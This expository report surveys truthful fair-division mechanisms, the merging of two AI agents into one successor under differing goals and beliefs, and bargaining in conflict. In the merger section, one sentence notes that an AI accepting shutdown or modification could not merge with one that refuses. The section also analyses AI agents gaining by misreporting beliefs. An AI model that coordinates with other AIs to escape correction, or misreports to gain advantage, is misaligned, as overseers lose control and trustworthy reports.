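Gibbard extended his analysis to lotteries in 1977. Suppose agents can again rank three or more outcomes in any order, and a rule uses only these rankings and never selects an outcome when there is another that all the agents prefer. The rule is then truthful in expectation only if it is a random dictatorship, which draws an agent with fixed probabilities and selects that agent's favourite outcome. Two agents that flip a coin to decide whose goal to pursue are using such a rule.

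A random dictatorship gives all three items to either Ann or Bob, so each has an expected value of 5. Flipping a separate coin for each item gives the same expected values. Both lotteries are truthful, and before the draw neither agent prefers the other's chances to its own. But neither lottery depends on the agents' preferences, so the expected total is only 10, while giving x to Ann and the rest to Bob would yield 14.

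Random serial dictatorship makes some use of preferences. In a random order, each agent takes its favourite remaining items, up to a quota. Each agent has only one turn, so it has no reason to save a favourite for later. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann or Bob picks one item, and the other gets the remaining two. If Ann wins, she takes x, and the outcome is worth 5 to her and 9 to Bob. If Bob wins, he takes y, and the outcome is worth 6 to Ann and 5 to him. On average, Ann gets 5.5 and Bob gets 7.

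This still wastes value. Both agents would do better if Ann always got x, Bob always got z, and Ann got y a quarter of the time, with averages of 6 for Ann and 7.75 for Bob. A quota of two items would also have worked well, with averages of 7 and 6.5. But if Ann valued the items at 8, 0.5 and 1.5 and Bob valued them at 1.5, 0.5 and 8, each would average only 5 under a quota of two, compared with 8.25 under a quota of one. The operator has to choose the quota before seeing the reports, or the agents will lie to influence it.

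Waste can also occur when each agent may have only one item. Suppose four agents want two items. Two of them value item *a* at 10 and item *b* at 1, and the other two value *b* at 10 and *a* at 1. Under random serial dictatorship, each agent gets its favourite with probability 5/12 and the other item with probability 1/12, for an expected value of 4.25. If agents with opposite preferences swapped their chances of the item they value less, each agent would get its favourite with probability 1/2, for an expected value of 5.

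### Probabilistic serial and Zhou's theorem

Probabilistic serial, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced in 2001, avoids this kind of waste. The rule treats each item as a unit of probability. All agents "eat" at the same speed, each starting with its favourite item and moving to the best remaining one when that runs out. The fraction of an item that an agent eats is its chance of getting it. In the example with four agents, each eats half of its favourite, so each has an expected value of 5.

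This rule can reward lying. If Ann and Bob are honest, she eats x while he eats y, and then they share z, so she expects 5.5 and he expects 7. If Ann instead ranks y first, they finish it together, and then she eats all of x while he eats z. She now expects 7 and he expects 6.5. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which an agent whose favourite nobody else wants does better by competing first for an item that others also like.

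When each agent can receive only one item, probabilistic serial offers weaker protection against lying. If a lie raises an agent's chance of getting one of its top *k* items for some *k*, it must lower that chance for another *k*. But the lie may still raise the agent's expected value by improving its chance of getting its second choice at the expense of its first.

*Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (Sun and Chen, 2024) summarises a theorem that Lin Zhou proved in 1990. When *n* items go to *n* agents and *n* is at least three, no mechanism, even one that uses a lottery, is truthful, efficient and symmetric. Symmetric means that agents with identical reports have the same expected value. Efficiency here applies to expected values, so the loss from 5 to 4.25 in the example with four agents counts as inefficiency. Random serial dictatorship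 is not efficient in this sense, and serial dictatorship in a fixed order is not symmetric.

### Withholding items in place of payment

Cole and colleagues found a substitute for payments, which is to throw part of the resources away. Their partial allocation mechanism assumes that the items are divisible, or that shares of an item stand for chances of getting it. It has three steps:

1. Find the proportionally fair division, which maximises the product of the agents' values.
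2. For each agent, work out the product of the other agents' values in this division, and what that product would be if the agent were absent.
3. Give the agent the first product divided by the second, as a fraction of its share. Discard the rest.

In the example, Ann gets x, Bob gets z, and they split y. If Ann gets a fraction *a* of y, the product of their values is (5 + 4*a*)(9 − 5*a*), which is highest at *a* = 0.275. The proportionally fair division is worth 6.1 to Ann and 7.625 to Bob. Without Ann, Bob would get everything, worth 10 to him, so Ann keeps 7.625/10, or 76.25%, of her share. Bob likewise keeps 61% of his. Each ends up with about 4.65, which is less than the 5 they would expect from coin flips.

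Ann does best by reporting honestly because her final value is her value for her share, multiplied by Bob's reported value for his and divided by 10. The 10 doesn't depend on her report, and the mechanism chooses the division that maximises the product of the reported values, so an honest report maximises her final value. If she reports her values for x and y swapped, the value of her share before any is discarded rises to 7, but she keeps only 65% of it and ends up with 4.55. The discarded fraction works like a VCG payment, with a product of values in place of a sum.

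With *n* equally weighted agents, the mechanism guarantees each at least

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

of its proportionally fair value. This is 1/2 for two agents and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/*e*, about 37%, as the number grows. The worst case for two agents is a single item, since each would get half of it and then lose half of that. Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent more than (*n* + 1)/2*n* of its proportionally fair value, which is 3/4 for two agents. If values are additive, the outcome is also envy-free.

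An equal split gives each agent 1/*n* of its total value, so with two agents it offers the same guarantee as the partial allocation mechanism without discarding anything. The mechanism is more useful in larger groups. With ten agents, it guarantees each agent 39% of its proportionally fair value, while an equal split guarantees only 10%. The mechanism also does well when tastes differ sharply, because an agent that takes nothing the others want keeps its whole share. When two agents' totals are both 10, the mechanism beats coin flips if the product of their proportionally fair values exceeds 50. Ann and Bob's product is 46.5, so coin flips are better for them.

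*Positive results for mechanism design without money* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2013) presents a truthful mechanism for two agents that guarantees two thirds of the highest possible total value when each agent's values are scaled to the same sum. The mechanism runs both partial allocation and another rule, then returns the outcome with the higher total (*Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, 2019).

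Combining partial allocation with an equal split illustrates why such a combination can be truthful. When Ann's and Bob's values for the items add up to the same total, partial allocation gives them equal value, so they agree on whether it is better than an equal split. Whatever Ann reports, she gets either half her total value or at most what partial allocation would have given her if she had reported honestly.

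Cole and colleagues' 2012 paper also has a mechanism for cases with far more agents than items, such as the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Suppose each agent had one token to spend, and let *p* be the price of an item when demand equals supply. The mechanism guarantees each agent at least a fraction of its proportionally fair value, equal to the lowest *p*/⌈*p*⌉ among the items, where ⌈*p*⌉ is *p* rounded up. If every price is at least 20 tokens, the guarantee is over 95%. For Ann and Bob, the prices would be about 0.82, 0.66 and 0.52, so the guarantee would be only 52%.

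### Dividing items with a scoring rule

A mechanism can also leave liars worse off without discarding anything. Bu and Tao credit Rupert Freeman and co-authors with a class of truthful rules that respond to agents' values but stay close to an equal split. The Brier score, which underlies the Even Odds bet, can be used to build such a rule. Ann's values, as fractions of her total, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so they have the same form as a forecast of three possible events. Her value for shares of x, y and z is like her expected winnings from a bet that pays those shares of a pot.

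Suppose the operator scores each agent's fractions as a forecast for each item in turn, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives Ann a share of

1/2 + (Ann's score − Bob's score)/2.

Ann's scores are 0.79, 0.69 and 0.39, and Bob's are 0.39, 0.79 and 0.69. Ann therefore gets 70% of x, 45% of y and 35% of z, and Bob gets the rest. Each agent expects 5.65, which is more than they would expect from coin flips. If Ann swaps her values for x and y in her report, she expects only 5.60. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, an honest report of the fractions does better than any other report. With coin flips, a careless report would do as well as an honest one.

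The table compares the methods in the running example. Where there is a draw, the values are averages.

| Method | Ann | Bob | Total | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, Ann first, both honest | 6 | 5 | 11 | No |
| Taking turns, Ann picks y first | 9 | 4 | 13 | No |
| Coin flip for each item | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Random order, first agent picks one item | 5.5 | 7 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Random order, first agent picks two items | 7 | 6.5 | 13.5 | Yes |
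| Probabilistic serial, both honest | 5.5 | 7 | 12.5 | No |
| Proportionally fair division | 6.1 | 7.63 | 13.73 | No |
| Partial allocation | 4.65 | 4.65 | 9.30 | In expectation |
| Scoring-rule division | 5.65 | 5.65 | 11.30 | In expectation |

### Fairness before and after the draw

A lottery can be fair before the draw and still produce a very unfair result. Sun and Chen mention the rule that gives everything to one agent chosen at random. No agent has reason to envy another before the draw, but afterward every agent except the winner has nothing. Flipping a coin for each item is less extreme, but with two agents and three items, one agent still gets everything a quarter of the time.

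Bu and Tao show how two agents can have both kinds of fairness. The mechanism divides the items into two bundles so that, whichever bundle an agent gets, it doesn't envy the other by more than one item. Such a division always exists for additive values. A coin flip then assigns the bundles. For Ann and Bob, one bundle is y and the other is x and z. Ann gets a value of 4 or 6, and Bob gets 5 either way. Each agent has a 50% chance of getting each item, so it expects half its total value, whatever it reports. Honesty is therefore optimal in expectation, but lying does equally well.

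Giving every agent an equal chance of every item no longer works with three agents. Bu and Tao give an example with four items:

| | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *g*₃ | *g*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent Q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent R | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

P must get at least one of *g*₁, *g*₃ and *g*₄. Otherwise it would have at most *g*₂, and another agent would have at least two of the items P prefers. With a one-third chance of each, P gets one of these three items on average, so it must get exactly one every time. Similarly, Q must get exactly one of *g*₂, *g*₃ and *g*₄, and R exactly one of *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃. Equal chances require R to get *g*₃ a third of the time, but when it does, no division of the other items both meets these conditions and is envy-free up to one item.

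For three agents, Bu and Tao's mechanism instead sorts the items into groups of three by one agent's ranking. That agent has a one-third chance of getting each item. If the other two have different favourites within a group, each gets its own favourite with probability 2/3. The mechanism is truthful in expectation, and after the draw no agent envies another once one item is added to its own share and one is removed from the other's. For *n* agents, Bu and Tao prove a similar guarantee with (*n* − 1)² items added and *n* − 1 removed. With ten agents, that means adding 81 items and removing 9, so the guarantee is weak unless there are far more items than agents. Without random draws, no truthful mechanism can guarantee that adding and removing any fixed numbers of items will eliminate envy, even for two agents.

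Bu and Tao prove that if each item can have one of three values to an agent, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation and also efficient can guarantee any such limit on envy, even for two agents. If there are only two possible values, they give a mechanism that is truthful in expectation, efficient and envy-free up to one item.

### Guaranteeing a share of the items

Guarantees based on the maximin share are easier to extend to many agents. Bu and Tao guaranteed each of *n* agents 1/*n* of its maximin share after the draw. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, raised this to

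1/(*H* + 2), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1).

With 100 agents, this is about 14% instead of 1%. The mechanism needs only each agent's ranking of the items. No method, truthful or not, that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*). For two agents, a separate mechanism guarantees two thirds. In both mechanisms, before the draw, each agent also expects at least 1/*n* of its total value.

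The mechanism for *n* agents starts with a truthful lottery whose outcomes can be very unfair, then replaces it with a fairer lottery that keeps each agent's chance of getting each item the same. For example, suppose two agents rank 100 items in the same order. A coin flip decides which agent picks one item, and the other gets the remaining 99, so each agent has a 50% chance of getting each item. Splitting the items into two bundles of 50 and flipping a coin for them gives the same chances. With additive values, an agent's expected value depends only on its chance of getting each item, so honesty is still best on average.

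But the new lottery is no longer universally truthful, meaning truthful for every possible draw. Each draw of a universally truthful mechanism selects a truthful deterministic rule, so all the limits on such rules apply again. A truthful lottery can therefore guarantee fairness after the draw only if agents care only about their average value across draws. A cautious agent may want to lie to influence how the operator forms the bundles.

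Babaioff and colleagues' mechanism publishes every possible outcome with its probability, and there are at most *n* × *m* outcomes for *m* items. Agents can check before the draw that they are getting the promised chances, which would be hard if a program output only the result.

They also conjectured that a mechanism that uses values as well as rankings could guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximin share for any number of agents. Ma, Tao and Wang proved this in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (September 2026). Their mechanism guarantees each agent at least 1/6 of its maximin share after every draw and is envy-free before the draw. It needs at most *m*(*n* − 1) + 1 possible outcomes. For up to 31 agents, the earlier formula gives a higher guarantee, such as 24% with five.

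### Many items with random values

The impossibility proofs rely on carefully chosen values, such as two agents that both want the same two items and almost nothing else. Such conflicts matter less when there are many items and tastes vary. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 items to divide, and each agent's value for each item is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The operator splits the items into two sets of 50, and each agent picks its favourite 25 from one set and gets the 25 that the other leaves. This mechanism is truthful and needs no random draw. Ann expects to value her own bundle at about 31 and Bob's at about 19, so envy is very unlikely. The agents' combined value is about 93% of what the operator could achieve by giving each item to the agent that values it more.

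*Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and Zhang, 2026) shows that if two agents' values for the items all come independently from the same distribution, a truthful mechanism can always achieve at least (2 + √2)/4, about 85%, of the best total value on average as the number of items grows. No truthful mechanism can guarantee more for every distribution. In the worst case, most values are 0 or 1 but a few are enormous, and an agent picking its favourite items can't tell which of them the other agent values enormously. If the average value is 1 per item, the best total is then about 1.66 per item, and no truthful mechanism gets more than about 1.41.

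For any number of agents, Halpern and colleagues' best truthful mechanism achieves about 74.5% of the maximum total value. Another truthful mechanism achieves half the maximum and is also envy-free with high probability, meaning that the chance of envy approaches zero as the number of items grows. If honest reporting only has to be each agent's best strategy on average, a mechanism can come arbitrarily close to the maximum and still be envy-free with high probability, and it doesn't need the distribution of agents' values as input.

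These results assume that agents' values are independent. Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, allow two agents' values for the same item to be correlated, and require only truthfulness in expectation. They prove that their mechanism is envy-free with high probability if the number of items grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. Each agent's average value for an item must stay above a fixed minimum. Any two agents' relative values must also differ by at least a fixed amount on average, so the result doesn't cover agents with identical tastes.

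The mechanism turns each agent's reported values into bids that add up to 1 and divides each item according to the bids. It adds a dummy agent that brings the total bid for every item up to *n*, the number of real agents, and then splits the dummy's portion equally among them. Without the dummy, an agent's best bids would depend on everyone else's. For example, suppose two agents bid 0.2 and 0.4 for an item. The dummy bids 1.4, so the initial shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, and the final shares are 45% and 55%. Because the mechanism computes the best bids for each agent's reported values, agents can't gain by lying. It then assigns whole items by a lottery that preserves each agent's expected value.

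### Honesty when agents know little about each other

Ann's lie in the turn-taking example works because she knows that Bob will leave x until last. If she instead thinks his six possible rankings are equally likely, honesty is her best strategy. Taking x first gives her an expected 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, because Bob is equally likely to take y or z next. Taking y first gives her an expected 4 + 3 = 7, because he is equally likely to take x or z.

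Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues generalize this result in *Getting More by Knowing Less*. They show that a variation of taking turns is truthful on average for any number of agents with neutral beliefs, meaning that the agents consider no item more likely than another to be popular. This holds, for example, when each agent's values for all the items come independently from the same distribution. The outcome is always envy-free up to one item, without a random draw. It also satisfies a form of efficiency based on rankings, in which no other division gives every agent at least as many of its top *k* items for every *k*.

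Some obstacles remain even under the weaker requirement. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that choosing the division with the highest total value, the highest product of the agents' values or the best result for the worst-off agent isn't truthful on average, even with very simple neutral beliefs. If the outcome must be one that no lottery can improve on, a mechanism that is truthful on average can't even guarantee that every agent that values at least *n* of the items gets something it values.

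A single earlier negotiation could also end Ann's neutral beliefs by showing her that Bob wants y and z. She would then gain again by taking y first. However, Gkatzelis and colleagues cite a later result by Amanatidis and co-authors that limits the harm. When agents with additive values take turns and their strategies are in equilibrium, the outcome is still envy-free up to one item by their true values. Bob gets z, which he values at 4, and Ann gets x and y, which he values at 6 together. Without y, her bundle would be worth only 1 to him.

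## Building one successor for two agents with different goals and beliefs

Two AI agents could pool their resources instead of dividing them, and hand everything to a new agent that serves both. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares the agents to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers loyal to the owners. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because AIs could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

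Not every pair of AIs could build a single successor together. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

### Paperclips and staples

The obvious design for a successor, which maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, fails in an example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). One AI has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants at least 60% to become staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a destructive war or each converted half the universe.

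Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of success without a merger. A successor with all their resources would have a 90% chance if it pursued only paperclips and an 80% chance if it pursued only staples. If it gives paperclips a weight of *w* and staples a weight of 1 − *w*, pursuing paperclips is worth 0.9*w* to it and pursuing staples is worth 0.8(1 − *w*). It pursues only paperclips if *w* is above 8/17, or about 47%, and only staples if *w* is below that. With equal weights, the staple AI's chance of success would drop from 30% to zero, so it refuses to merge. Raising the weight on staples enough to satisfy it would reduce the paperclip AI's chance to zero instead.

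The two AIs can solve the problem by handing over their resources, flipping a coin that both trust, and building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI has a 45% chance of success and the staple AI has a 40% chance, so both prefer this to staying apart. They have to give up their resources before the flip, because the loser would otherwise want to keep its own.

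The coin is unnecessary if nobody knows in advance which goal will be easier to achieve. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever turned out to be more achievable, and each AI might accept that gamble.

In a related proposal, the agents agree on a probability distribution over weights, draw from it once, and build a successor with the weights they draw. This helps when two agents must divide a dollar and care only about their expected share. Any unequal weights give the whole dollar to one agent, and equal weights leave the successor indifferent between all divisions. Giving each agent a 50% chance of having the higher weight gives each an expected 50 cents. But randomising leaves both worse off if they prefer a compromise to a gamble. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, fixed equal weights split the dollar evenly and give each a utility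 of 0.71, while a coin flip for the whole dollar gives each an average utility of 0.5.

Dai concluded that two rational AIs might willingly merge into something that is irrational under standard decision theory. An expected-utility maximiser values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' values, so it can't strictly prefer a coin flip between paperclips and staples to both of the sure options. The two AIs as a group need the coin flip, because one would veto paperclips and the other would veto staples. So no single utility function describes how the group chooses, although one does describe the successor after the flip. At a weight of exactly 8/17, a maximiser would be indifferent between flipping the coin and pursuing paperclips without flipping.

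### When the agents also disagree about facts

According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if two agents have the same beliefs, every efficient policy for their successor maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights can be inefficient if the agents' beliefs differ and each agent judges a policy by its own beliefs.

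In his example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

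A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. It always gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if her weight is above 2/3, and halves the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two of these options, but one person still expects no more than 20.

Critch's theorem says how the weights must change. After each observation, an efficient successor chooses the action that maximises

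*w*ᴬ × *P*ᴬ × *E*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ × *P*ᴮ × *E*ᴮ,

where *w*ᴬ is Alice's starting weight, *P*ᴬ is the probability that her beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, given its actions, and *E*ᴬ is her expected utility by her own updated beliefs. The other three terms are the same for Bob. If they share the same beliefs, *P*ᴬ and *P*ᴮ are always equal, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

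The proof uses an imaginary coin flip to decide whether Alice's or Bob's account of the world is true. Each person's starting weight is the probability that their account is the true one, and only that person's utility then counts. A policy is efficient for Alice and Bob exactly when it is optimal for this imaginary problem, for some starting weights. The successor never sees how the coin landed, so it has to infer the result from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the person who predicted those observations better gains weight. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction and that being right about the facts doesn't make someone's goals correct. Alice and Bob accept the shifting weights because each expects to benefit from them.

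In effect, the weights settle a bet between Alice and Bob on the cake's colour. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. The robot makes such a bet only if it's worth the risk to them. If each were 60% sure of their colour, the ratio would be 3 to 2, and the robot would halve the cake whatever it saw. That is better for both, since half the cake is worth 20 to each and a winner-takes-all bet would give each an expected 18.

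Over many observations, the weights can become very unequal. If Alice repeatedly gives 80% probability to what happens and Bob gives it 40%, the ratio of her weight to his doubles each time and reaches 1,024 times its starting value after ten observations. If someone gives zero probability to something that happens, their weight drops to zero and never recovers.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) simulated an agent crossing a frozen lake on behalf of two principals. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a move would fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight in the agent's decisions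 by 1/0.8. After eight moves that weight had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell to zero because that principal had believed failure was impossible.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the second principal, who lost, would expect at each step. The expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A principal in that position may want to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell (2017) likewise note in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts work only if the parties keep to them after the bets have been settled.

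The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Critch suggests that if Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she might give up some of her weight in return for it, but he leaves how to design such an exchange to future work.

### The gain from misreporting a belief

Belief-dependent weights are efficient if the successor knows what each agent believes, but if it has to ask, the agents can gain by lying. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the successor divides a resource between them, and each agent's utility is the logarithm of its share. Alice thinks some event is 80% likely, and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. The successor will divide the resource after it learns whether the event happened.

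If both are honest and the event happens, the successor gives Alice the share *x* that maximises 0.8 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*), which is 0.8/1.2, or 2/3. If the event doesn't happen, it maximises 0.2 ln *x* + 0.6 ln(1 − *x*), so she gets 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. If she reports *r* instead of 80%, her expected utility is

[0.8 ln *r* + 0.2 ln(1 − *r*)] − [0.8 ln(*r* + 0.4) + 0.2 ln(1.6 − *r*)].

The first bracket is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is highest when she reports honestly. The second bracket works like the price of a bet, and she can lower it by reporting a smaller probability. Her best report is about 69%, though any report between about 57% and 80% is better for her than the truth.

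The last two columns of the table show the guaranteed share that each agent would value as much as the gamble, given its true beliefs.

| Reports by Alice and Bob | Alice's share if the event happens | Alice's share if it doesn't | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal split | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% and 40%, both honest | 66.7% | 25.0% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| 69% and 40%, Alice lies | 63.3% | 34.1% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
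| 72% and 52%, both lie | 58.3% | 36.4% | 53.1% | 53.7% |

The last row is an equilibrium, in which each agent's lie is its best response to the other's. Both do worse than if they had been honest, but better than with an equal split. In general, when two agents of this kind disagree, each does best by reporting a probability between its own and the one the other reports.

Alice gains less by lying in a larger group, because her report has less effect on the price. If she faced ten agents with equal weights who all reported 40%, her best report would be about 78%.

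The partial allocation mechanism of Cole and colleagues would remove the incentive to lie by withholding part of each agent's share. With logarithmic utilities, keeping a fraction *f* of a share changes the agent's utility by ln *f* whatever it believes, so withholding works exactly like a payment. Alice would keep 54.2% of her share and Bob 54.8% of his. But the result would be worth only 29.7% of the resource to each, whereas ignoring their beliefs and splitting the resource equally would give each 50%.

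Critch lists honest reporting fifth among six open problems, ordered by increasing difficulty. He writes that an agent might exaggerate how well it could do without an agreement, or misreport its beliefs to exaggerate how much the successor's decisions matter to it. Critch and Russell call for bargaining models in which the principals can partly detect each other's intentions. The 2018 paper doesn't discuss misreporting.

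A NeurIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) thought that the scheme prevents cheating, since principals benefit from providing a model that predicts the observations well. This is only partly true. In the example above, a large lie reduces Alice's weight so much that she ends up worse off, but a moderate lie benefits her. Another reviewer objected that the principals may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. If Alice and Bob knew each other's beliefs, as the theorem assumes, Bob would notice her lie, but he might be unable to prove it to whoever builds the successor.

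### Choosing the weights or the odds

Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights because, as Critch notes, a successor that serves only one agent is also efficient. One way to choose weights is to put both utilities on a common scale and add them. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against this because it can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. In the example of the paperclip and staple AIs, both utilities already run from 0 to 1, and adding them leaves the staple AI with nothing.

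Treutlein considers Nash's bargaining solution a more natural point of agreement. It maximises the product of the agents' gains. If each AI has a 30% chance of success on its own, the coin should land on paperclips 47.9% of the time. The paperclip AI then has a 43.1% chance of success and the staple AI 41.7%.

Another procedure gives the same answer. The AIs choose one of themselves at random to set the coin's odds, and that AI must leave the other at least its 30%. The paperclip AI would set the probability of paperclips at 62.5% and the staple AI would set it at 33.3%, for an average of 47.9%.

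Both methods reward lies about what an agent would get without a deal. If the staple AI convinces the other AI that it would have a 40% chance of success on its own, its chance of success after the merger rises from 41.7% to 46.7%.

### Fairness among an agent's possible types

When an agent has private information, its demands can also reveal what it knows. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* illustrates this with a seller who knows the quality of an item. A high-quality item is worth $5 to the seller and $10 to the buyer. A low-quality item is worth nothing to the seller and $5 to the buyer. The buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that the item is high-quality.

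Suppose the seller can dictate the terms, as long as the buyer doesn't expect to lose. The seller could charge $7, the item's average value to the buyer, whatever the quality. A seller with a high-quality item would gain $2, and one with a low-quality item would gain $7.

Alternatively, the seller could state the quality and charge what the item is worth to the buyer, $10 or $5. To keep the seller honest, a sale at $10 can go ahead only half the time. On average, a seller with a low-quality item then gains $5 whether it lies or tells the truth, and a seller with a high-quality item gains $2.50.

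The high-quality seller prefers the second plan and the low-quality seller prefers the first. But if only low-quality sellers asked for $7, the buyer would realise that the item was worth $5 and refuse, so both types of seller must make the same demand. Following earlier work by Myerson, Salamanca argues that they should demand the second plan, because the buyer can accept it whatever he infers from the demand about the item's quality, and no other honest plan would make one type of seller better off without making the other worse off.

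If the buyer could dictate the terms, it would offer $0. Only a low-quality seller would accept, and the buyer would expect to gain 0.6 × $5 = $3. Offering $5 would attract both types but would bring the buyer only $2.

Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extends Nash's solution to problems like this using three axioms:

- **Random dictatorship.** If it is clear what each agent would demand as dictator, and a fair coin flip between the two demands is efficient, the coin flip is the solution.
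- **Extension.** If the solution to a larger problem is still possible when some options disappear, it should remain the solution.
- **Probability invariance.** The solution depends on probabilities and utilities only through their products, so it is the same if an outcome is twice as likely but matters half as much.

The extension axiom is needed because a coin flip between dictators can be wasteful. In Salamanca's example, an item is worth nothing to its seller and $10 to the buyer, and both know this. The seller must pay a 60% tax on any income above $5. If the seller were dictator, he would charge $10 and keep $7. If the buyer were dictator, she would pay nothing and gain $10. A coin flip gives the seller an average of $3.50 and the buyer an average of $5, but a price of $5 would give them $5 each. Without the tax, the coin flip would also average $5 each. Since that outcome is still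 possible with the tax, the axiom selects it.

Harsanyi and Selten (1972) had already proposed a different extension in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. They maximise the product of the gains of all possible types, each raised to the power of that type's probability. They apply it to the equilibria of a particular bargaining game, but one can also apply it to every honest trading plan, as in the table for the item of uncertain quality.

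| Plan | Gain to high-quality seller | Gain to low-quality seller | Gain to buyer | Chance that a high-quality item sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $7 | $2.00 | $7.00 | $0 | 100% |
| Seller's demand | $2.50 | $5.00 | $0 | 50% |
| Buyer's demand | $0 | $0 | $3.00 | 0% |
| Myerson: coin flip between the two demands | $1.25 | $2.50 | $1.50 | 25% |
| Harsanyi and Selten's product | $0.75 | $4.50 | $1.50 | 75% |

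The two solutions give the buyer the same amount but treat the two types of seller very differently. Myerson's is better for a seller with a high-quality item, but it prevents three quarters of the sales of such items, each of which would create $5 of surplus. Harsanyi and Selten's product leads to more trade and gives most of the benefit to the seller with a low-quality item.

An AI negotiating a merger is in the seller's position if it alone knows how much its resources would help the other AI's goal. It may have to accept terms that would be fair to an AI with better or worse resources, because asking for terms that fit its own resources would reveal what they are.

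## Settling a conflict when strength is private

An agent that turns down a sale or a merger keeps what it has, but one that turns down a settlement in a conflict may not, because the other agent can try to take the disputed resource by force. Force here can mean an army, a lawsuit, a price war or a cyberattack. What each agent gets without a deal therefore depends on the strength of both, and each may know more about its own strength than the other does.

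### The range of peaceful splits

Fighting uses up resources, so there is always some peaceful split that would leave both sides better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, builds his analysis of war on this point. Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 1, A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ. A expects *p* − *c*ᴬ from a fight and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ, so both prefer any split that gives A a share between

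*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ.

The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the total cost of the fight. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose $20 by fighting. Each expects $30 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the resource is divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisible resources cause many wars, since the sides can usually pay each other, add other issues to the deal or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families instead of fighting over them.

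That leaves two main reasons for rational sides to fight. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

### Disagreement and private evidence

Suppose A gives itself a 70% chance of winning, B gives itself 60%, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A won't accept less than 0.6 and B won't accept less than 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so no split satisfies both. In general, no split satisfies both if the two probabilities add up to more than 1 plus their combined losses from fighting.

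Fearon argues that such a disagreement can't by itself explain a war between fully rational sides. He follows Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information assign the same probabilities. Each side should therefore treat the other's confidence as evidence. If they pooled what they knew, there would again be splits that both prefer to fighting. Wars are complicated, so military analysts may also disagree when they have the same evidence. Fearon attributes this kind of disagreement, which sharing evidence won't resolve, to limits on the analysts' rationality.

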